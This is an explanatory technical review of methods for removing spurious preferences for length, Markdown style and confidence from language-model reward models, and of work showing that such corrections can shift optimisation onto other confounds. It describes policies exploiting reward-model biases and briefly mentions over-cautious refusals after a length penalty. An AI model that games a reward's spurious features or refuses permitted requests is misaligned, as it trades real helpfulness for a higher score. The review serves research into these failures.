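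Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback to compare Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier data augmentation method. For Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 79.1% with standard training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%. Another version of Crome, which predicts the preference for each pair directly, beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench, which paraphrases prompts and answers or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Adding any of the kinds of tie the team tried worked better on average than training on the quality pairs alone.

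They also prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and that causal attributes do not influence spurious ones. The second assumption fails for length whenever adding facts makes an answer longer. The rubric, which a language model writes, determines what counts as quality, so if it includes neat formatting as part of clarity, Crome will train the reward model to value formatting. Crome still outperformed RRM on both benchmarks when a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the rubrics and rewrites.

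### Recovering the features that are not confounded

Another approach separates the confound from everything else before fitting the reward. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when this is possible in principle. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response. Some of these variables, Z_S, depend on a measured surrogate S for the confound, such as the response's length. The rest, Z_C, are independent of S.

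Under the first theorem, data can determine Z_C, up to a reversible change of coordinates, if two main conditions hold. The text must determine the hidden variables exactly, and S must affect Z_S in enough ways that every event involving Z_S has different probabilities under at least two values of S. A reward fitted to the recovered Z_C can't depend on the confound.

However, it can't depend on any aspect of quality correlated with the surrogate S. If S is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness isn't independent of S, so it belongs to Z_S and the method discards it. Suppressing length uniformly has the same drawback. Although the theorem makes the separation possible, whether it is desirable depends on the choice of surrogate.

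The second theorem replaces the surrogate with several raters. Each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. The theorem gives conditions for recovering the variables that raters share, such as 3 and 4 when one rater uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5. The hidden variables and the raters' weights must each vary in enough independent directions, including among raters who use the same variables. The distribution of scores must also uniquely determine its parameters, as a normal distribution does.

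The shared variables are the unconfounded ones only if every rater uses all of Z_C and no spurious variable influences everyone. The method would treat a preference that every rater shares as quality, as in Community Notes. In practice, it approximates the hidden variables with variational inference, and Ng and colleagues tested the surrogate version on synthetic and text data. The guarantee concerns what ideal data can determine, so it doesn't ensure that a network trained on a finite dataset will find the right variables.

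### Removing style features from a trained reward model

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit a reward model's activations without retraining the model. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to break the activations into learned features. They ranked the features by how much more active each was on the Markdown versions and how consistent that difference was. While the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the top ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

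The test was RM-Bench, whose three splits separate style from correctness. In the Easy split, the correct response has the more elaborate style; in Normal, the styles match; and in Hard, the incorrect response is more elaborate. The table gives results for one of the six main reward models, including results for a simpler method that subtracts the mean difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer.

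| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Mean difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

Across the six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on the Easy split by 5.1. The gap between the two splits shrank only from about 42 points to 30. One likely reason is that RM-Bench also varies length, whereas SteerRM's features came from pairs that differed only in Markdown.

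Sun and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is necessary, but the simpler method they compare it with is a weak baseline because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including those already in plain text. In a linear reward, this would lower every score by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged. In the real network, it turned a preference for elaborate style into a strong preference for plain style. Projection would have been a fairer test because it removes only as much of a direction as each activation contains.

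Removing the selected features doesn't work equally well for every reward model. When Sun and colleagues removed features found in the Skywork model from another reward model, Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Since the styles match in the Normal split, the features must have contributed something useful there besides a preference for Markdown.

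### Changing the weight of each example

*Patterning* keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts in training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 comparisons from Skywork. They first measured each pair's *susceptibility*, which estimates how a chosen loss would respond if that pair counted for more:

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

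Here φ might be the loss on RM-Bench's Hard split, ℓ_z is the loss on training pair z, and L is the average training loss. The covariance is over many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. If the copies that fit pair z better than average also have lower loss on the Hard split, χ is negative, so giving z more weight should reduce the Hard loss.

The researchers then chose a target, such as a lower loss on Hard and a higher loss on Easy, and computed a weight for every pair:

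ρ_z = 1 + α · (χ⁺dμ)_z

The vector dμ contains the desired changes in the losses, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength. Pairs whose effects match the target get more weight, and pairs that work against it get less. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs before retraining the reward model. One target used the losses on the three splits. Another divided each split into five types of question, giving fifteen losses.

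| Training | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Target with three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Target with fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The gain on Hard comes partly from fitting the test, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose their targets and to measure the result. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their targets. With three losses, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard chat questions but barely changed on Hard coding questions.

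The weights' correlation with the winner's extra length was only −0.23, so they did more than penalise length. Reweighting by length alone overshot the target and lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. Still, the three-loss target caused a length-related failure on safety prompts that the model should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced this largely to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal, and confirmed it by ablation. These pairs resemble length bias, but the model also learns from them when refusing is wrong. Because patterning assigns a weight to each pair, a developer can inspect the weights for problems like this before retraining.

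### What each method requires

| Method | What someone must supply | Must someone name the confound? | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality | No, if the ties vary enough | Choices by a DPO-trained model |
| Selective Tie Learning | A pool of ties | Yes, to build the ties in these experiments | Linear models, and networks trained with DPO |
| Crome | Causal attributes, listed by a language model | No | Benchmarks and best-of-N selection |
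| Ng and colleagues, with a surrogate | A measure of the confound | Yes | Synthetic and text data |
| Ng and colleagues, without one | Scores from raters with different biases | No | Theory |
| SteerRM | Pairs that differ in one style, and a sparse autoencoder | Yes | Benchmarks |
| Patterning | A benchmark where the confound helps on some questions and hurts on others | Only when building the benchmark | Benchmarks |

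Methods that don't require naming the confound usually need some other judgement about quality. Crome requires a list of what makes an answer good, and tie training requires someone to recognise when two answers are equally good. Both are risky if whoever makes that judgement shares the original raters' bias. Methods that name the confound are less exposed to this risk, but they don't address confounds that nobody has thought of.

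Crome has the most direct evidence about selecting responses with the corrected reward. Srivastava and colleagues used it to pick the best of N responses from Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-4 compared its picks with those of a standard reward model. Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32, with the rest tied. Its lead grew because there were fewer ties; it won about 67% of the decided comparisons at both values of N. Its advantage therefore held up under stronger selection but did not increase, although the paper presents the growing lead as a sign of robustness to rare confounds. These results depend on GPT-4's judgments, which may be biased. Selecting from 32 responses also optimizes the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

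In the tie experiments, DPO had already optimised the policy, so the results reflect a trained policy's preferences. But the policy only chose between two given responses or hotels, so the tests didn't measure what it would write when free to add length or emojis. In the worked example, ties reduced the reward for each unit of length from 0.16 to 0.07. Optimising a policy against that reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 would still multiply the odds of a response one unit longer by about 4, compared with about 25 without the ties.

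## When removing one confound strengthens another

A reward that no longer depends on length can still depend on other confounds. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

q + 0.5·length + 0.3·confidence

where q is quality, the only thing its designers care about, and confidence is how sure the answer sounds. It scores three candidate answers.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Full reward | Reward without length |
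|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under the full reward, A, the long answer, scores highest. If the team removes the length term, B, the worst of the three, scores highest. The weight on confidence is 0.3 in both cases, but it decides the outcome only once A's larger length bonus is gone. Removing only part of the length term doesn't help, because A wins while the weight on length is above 0.2 and B wins below that. C can't win at any weight on length, because it is as long as B and so always scores lower than B.

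Training a policy gives the same result. If the reference model produces the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy for the full reward gives answer A 99.7% of the time. Without the length term, the best policy gives answer B 87% of the time. Average quality falls from 1.00 to 0.85, and average confidence rises from almost 0 to 1.7.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where removing one confound from a reward shifts optimisation onto another. They studied whether tests on a fixed set of answers can reveal this shift.

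### Reliance on a fixed set of answers

They measure reliance by regressing the reward on a list of features over the *audit distribution*, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which a team evaluates its reward model. If the vector Φ contains the features and R̃ is the learned reward, the coefficients are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φ·R̃]

A *single-axis mitigation* is any change to the reward that brings the coefficient of one chosen feature closer to zero. The standard version subtracts that feature's contribution:

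R̃′ = R̃ − gᵢ·φᵢ

On the audit distribution, this makes the chosen coefficient exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged. The coefficient will be zero on the same answers whatever happens in training, so measuring it on them again can't show whether the correction was a good idea.

The trained policy's answers follow a different distribution, the *policy-induced distribution*, and the coefficient from the audit may be wrong for them. For example, if a reward rises steeply with length among short answers and levels off among long ones, a slope estimated on short answers will be too steep for a policy that writes long ones. But a correction can do harm even when the coefficient is exactly right, as it is in the example with three answers.

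### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same reference model with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the change ΔJ in average true reward and the change Δⱼ in the average of each spurious feature j that the correction does not target.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
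|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The example is a harmful substitution. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for full success because the policy does improve, but another confound has also changed and may cause problems in a later round of training.

Some of these labels are broader than they sound. A correction that halves the length of every answer without changing quality or anything else counts as having no effect, although users might prefer the shorter answers. "Substitution" covers any change in another spurious feature, so a correction that makes answers both less confident and worse counts as harmful substitution. The comparison also uses only averages, which may not change if half of the answers become more confident and the other half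 less.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature was partly useful. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing several different fractions of the feature's contribution. If any fraction gives a higher true reward than the original, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

The outcome can also depend on which answers a team uses to estimate the coefficient. In one simulation, the reward contained the square of the targeted feature. Changing only the feature's average in the audit data shifted its estimated coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4 and the result from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

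### What an audit can't distinguish

The main theorem says that no score computed from the audit distribution can always tell a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. It holds the following fixed:

- the true reward, the learned reward and the correction
- the list of features, and which of them are spurious
- the audit distribution
- the strength of the KL penalty, β

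Only the reference model varies. The theorem states that there are four reference models that give identical audit scores but four different outcomes after training on the corrected reward.

The proof's construction describes each answer by its length, confidence and quality, each centered to have an average of zero. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. In the audit data, the three features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. All three coefficients are therefore 1, and the corrected reward is confidence + quality. None of this involves the reference model, so that model can't affect any audit score.

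Each reference model also produces normally distributed features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated, but length has a correlation of ρ_c with confidence and ρ_q with quality. For a reward with weights w, multiplying a normal density with covariance Σ by exp(reward/β) moves its mean to Σw/β. All three weights are 1 before the correction, which sets the weight on length to 0. The correction therefore changes average confidence by −ρ_c/β and average quality by −ρ_q/β. The table uses β = 1.

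| Outcome | ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

If a model's longer answers tend to be worse, rewarding length was lowering quality, so removing the reward for length helps. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward hurts. (The full proof also limits the features to a large finite range, because the theory assumes bounded rewards.)

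Confidence falls in the harmful substitution, although the word "substitution" suggests it should rise. The proof is easy to repair by setting ρ_c = −0.5, which makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the rest of that row unchanged. This would describe a model whose longer answers are more hesitant, so shortening them also makes them sound more confident.

### What the premises exclude

The theorem covers only scores computed on the audit answers, such as accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench. It doesn't cover evaluations of what a trained policy writes, such as Chatbot Arena. Those evaluations can help estimate the change in true reward, but they don't measure what happened to the other spurious features.

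The theorem lets the audit include the true reward of every answer, which no real benchmark can do. Even with those rewards, the audit can't distinguish the four cases, because knowing how good the benchmark's answers are doesn't show which answers a particular model will learn to write.

The most important premise is that the audit contains no information about the reference model. The result depends on that model, so it is unsurprising that the audit can't predict it. The theorem is a good argument against certifying a reward model once for use with any starting model, but a weaker one against testing a reward for one model the team knows well. If the audit answers come from the reference model and the team knows β, it can estimate both policies' averages by weighting each answer by exp(R̃/β), or by exp(R̃′/β) for the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception,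 but add that the estimates become unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model rarely produces.

The theorem also proves only that the four cases exist, not how often a good audit score goes with a bad outcome. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise, then optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' performance under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, when other reward models served as the true reward. An audit score is therefore informative in practice, even though it doesn't determine the outcome.

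Metrics that depend only on rankings, such as accuracy, also miss changes in the scale of the reward, even when the reference model is known. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but changes the policy. Subtracting a feature can also change the scale, and sometimes increases it. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5, two uncorrelated features have weights of 1, and all three have a variance of 1. If length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two, removing it raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2.0. Optimisation then pushes harder on the remaining features. Reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction would reveal this change.

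### What would be enough

A second theorem shows that a team can always tell the outcomes apart if it knows the true reward and the spurious features of the answers that both policies write. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these quantities, so the team only has to compute ΔJ and each Δⱼ and find the right cell of the table. The same comparison works for DPO because it doesn't depend on how the team produced the two policies.

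They recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They also recommend repeating this with two or more reference models from different families. This takes more compute than scoring a benchmark but much less than a full training run.

The theorem assumes that the team has the true reward and a complete list of spurious features. Without a complete list, a team can claim only that none of the features it measured changed. With a long list, some features will appear to change by chance. If a team tracks ten independent features that the correction doesn't affect and tests each at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of detecting at least one false change. Lamparth and colleagues chose not to adjust for multiple tests because they would rather raise a false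 alarm than miss a substitution.

### A length penalty on a small model

To look for substitution in a language model, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares multiple responses to the same prompt, here four. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four runs of 600 steps at each setting. The table gives the average of the four runs at each setting.

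| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

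The stronger penalty made responses shorter, as intended. It also made the model less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident in its answers, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, didn't change significantly.

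Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, from length to confidence. The evidence for harm is clearer than the evidence for substitution. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one, and about four fifths of that increase came from the fall in accuracy. They didn't test whether the reward's dependence on confidence contributed to the change. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. This is plausible, but the penalty could also have damaged the model's answers in another way, such as by increasing refusals, which they didn't measure.

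It is also debatable whether confidence was spurious here, meaning that it added no information about the true reward. Without a penalty, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72, but that figure compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't show whether the more confident of two answers to the same question is more likely to be right. If it is, confidence isn't spurious, and the result would count as overcorrection.

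The penalty may have been much stronger than necessary. Its size was fixed rather than based on how much the reward model favoured length. Unpenalised training added only 12 tokens to the average response, and Fein and colleagues had found that the newer Skywork reward models, including the Llama-based one of this size, already tended to penalise wordy solutions. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error. The fall was clear only at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than the original model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of penalising length than about the effect of removing a preference for it.

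At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for open-ended accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a margin of only about 0.03, so most of this range must come from differences between the four runs. The experiment also measured accuracy and confidence on trivia questions, while the training prompts were general instructions from UltraFeedback. The taxonomy defines its outcomes on a single set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't directly measure accuracy or confidence as the theory defines them.

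A larger model might hedge less because it can answer more questions correctly, or it might be better at exploiting other features that raise the reward. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one training set, so it can't show which. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, researchers applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, which the researchers attributed to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but didn't compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised model, so it isn't clear that the penalty caused the refusals.

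### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from every score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

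Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correction slightly strengthened the correlation between reward and length. The average size of this correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On AlpacaEval, the correlation was negative for all four newer reward models after the correction, so they now tended to score shorter answers higher.

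In an invented example, two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to a hard question have 300 and 400 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the longer answer to each question score 0.8 lower than the shorter one. A correction fitted across prompts can therefore replace a trend that never affected the policy with one that does.

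The effect on the selected answers was mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell with two of the reward models and rose with two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues used the same untuned settings for every reward model. Tuning might have improved these results, since Huang and colleagues provide a setting for the strength of the correction.

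The other correction comes from Fein and colleagues, who removed a length direction from the reward model's activations, estimated by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this correction brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so a test by another team would be useful. The contrast still suggests estimating and checking corrections within prompts as a precaution.

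These tests show that a correction can pass an audit and then fail when a team uses the reward. They don't show substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure any feature other than length. Where the correction made the selected answers worse, the researchers say the cause could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

### Length and sycophancy

Sycophancy could also change along with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. Responses that a language-model judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length might therefore make a model more sycophantic, since agreeing takes fewer words than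 explaining what someone did wrong.

This depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the researchers asked the models separately for a one-word verdict, the models that sided with the poster wrote responses only 15 characters shorter, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues reported that the relationship reverses when human and language-model judges disagree, but the later abstract and main text omit this. The data also describe what models write, not what a reward model prefers. In the training experiment, a length penalty could have increased sycophancy but had no significant effect on it.

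### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. They found that none reports enough evidence to show that a mitigation succeeded by their definition.

| Evidence on true reward after optimisation | Number of works |
|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose, but the work didn't track a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
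| Not measured | 13 |

The five include the data balancing that Singhal and colleagues tested, as well as the corrections by Huang and by Fein, whose failures appeared only in the re-tests. The 12 works in the second row may well describe successful mitigations. They measured whether the policy got better, which is what most developers would want to know, but the review's standard requires more. None of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained policy's answers, so if length corrections often make models overconfident, these works would not have detected it.

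### Who chooses the features and the judge

The standard also depends on which spurious features a team chooses to list. A team that lists only length can never find a substitution, because the definition requires a change in another listed feature. Requiring every team to report length, confidence and sycophancy would make it harder to choose a convenient list, but some features matter only for certain products. For example, a chatbot for doctors might need to track jargon.

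The true reward is even harder to measure. A team can use accuracy when questions have known answers, but for most other prompts it has to rely on human votes or a language-model judge, which may share the reward model's biases. Suppose a judge in the opening example scores quality correctly but also rewards confidence, with a weight of 0.3. It gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.4, so removing the length term appears to have improved the policy, when quality actually fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The team would record a harmful substitution as a contaminated success, or as a full success if it wasn't tracking confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge that is independent of the reward being optimised. This is difficult to arrange for open-ended prompts, since language-model judges and reward models often learn from similar human preferences.
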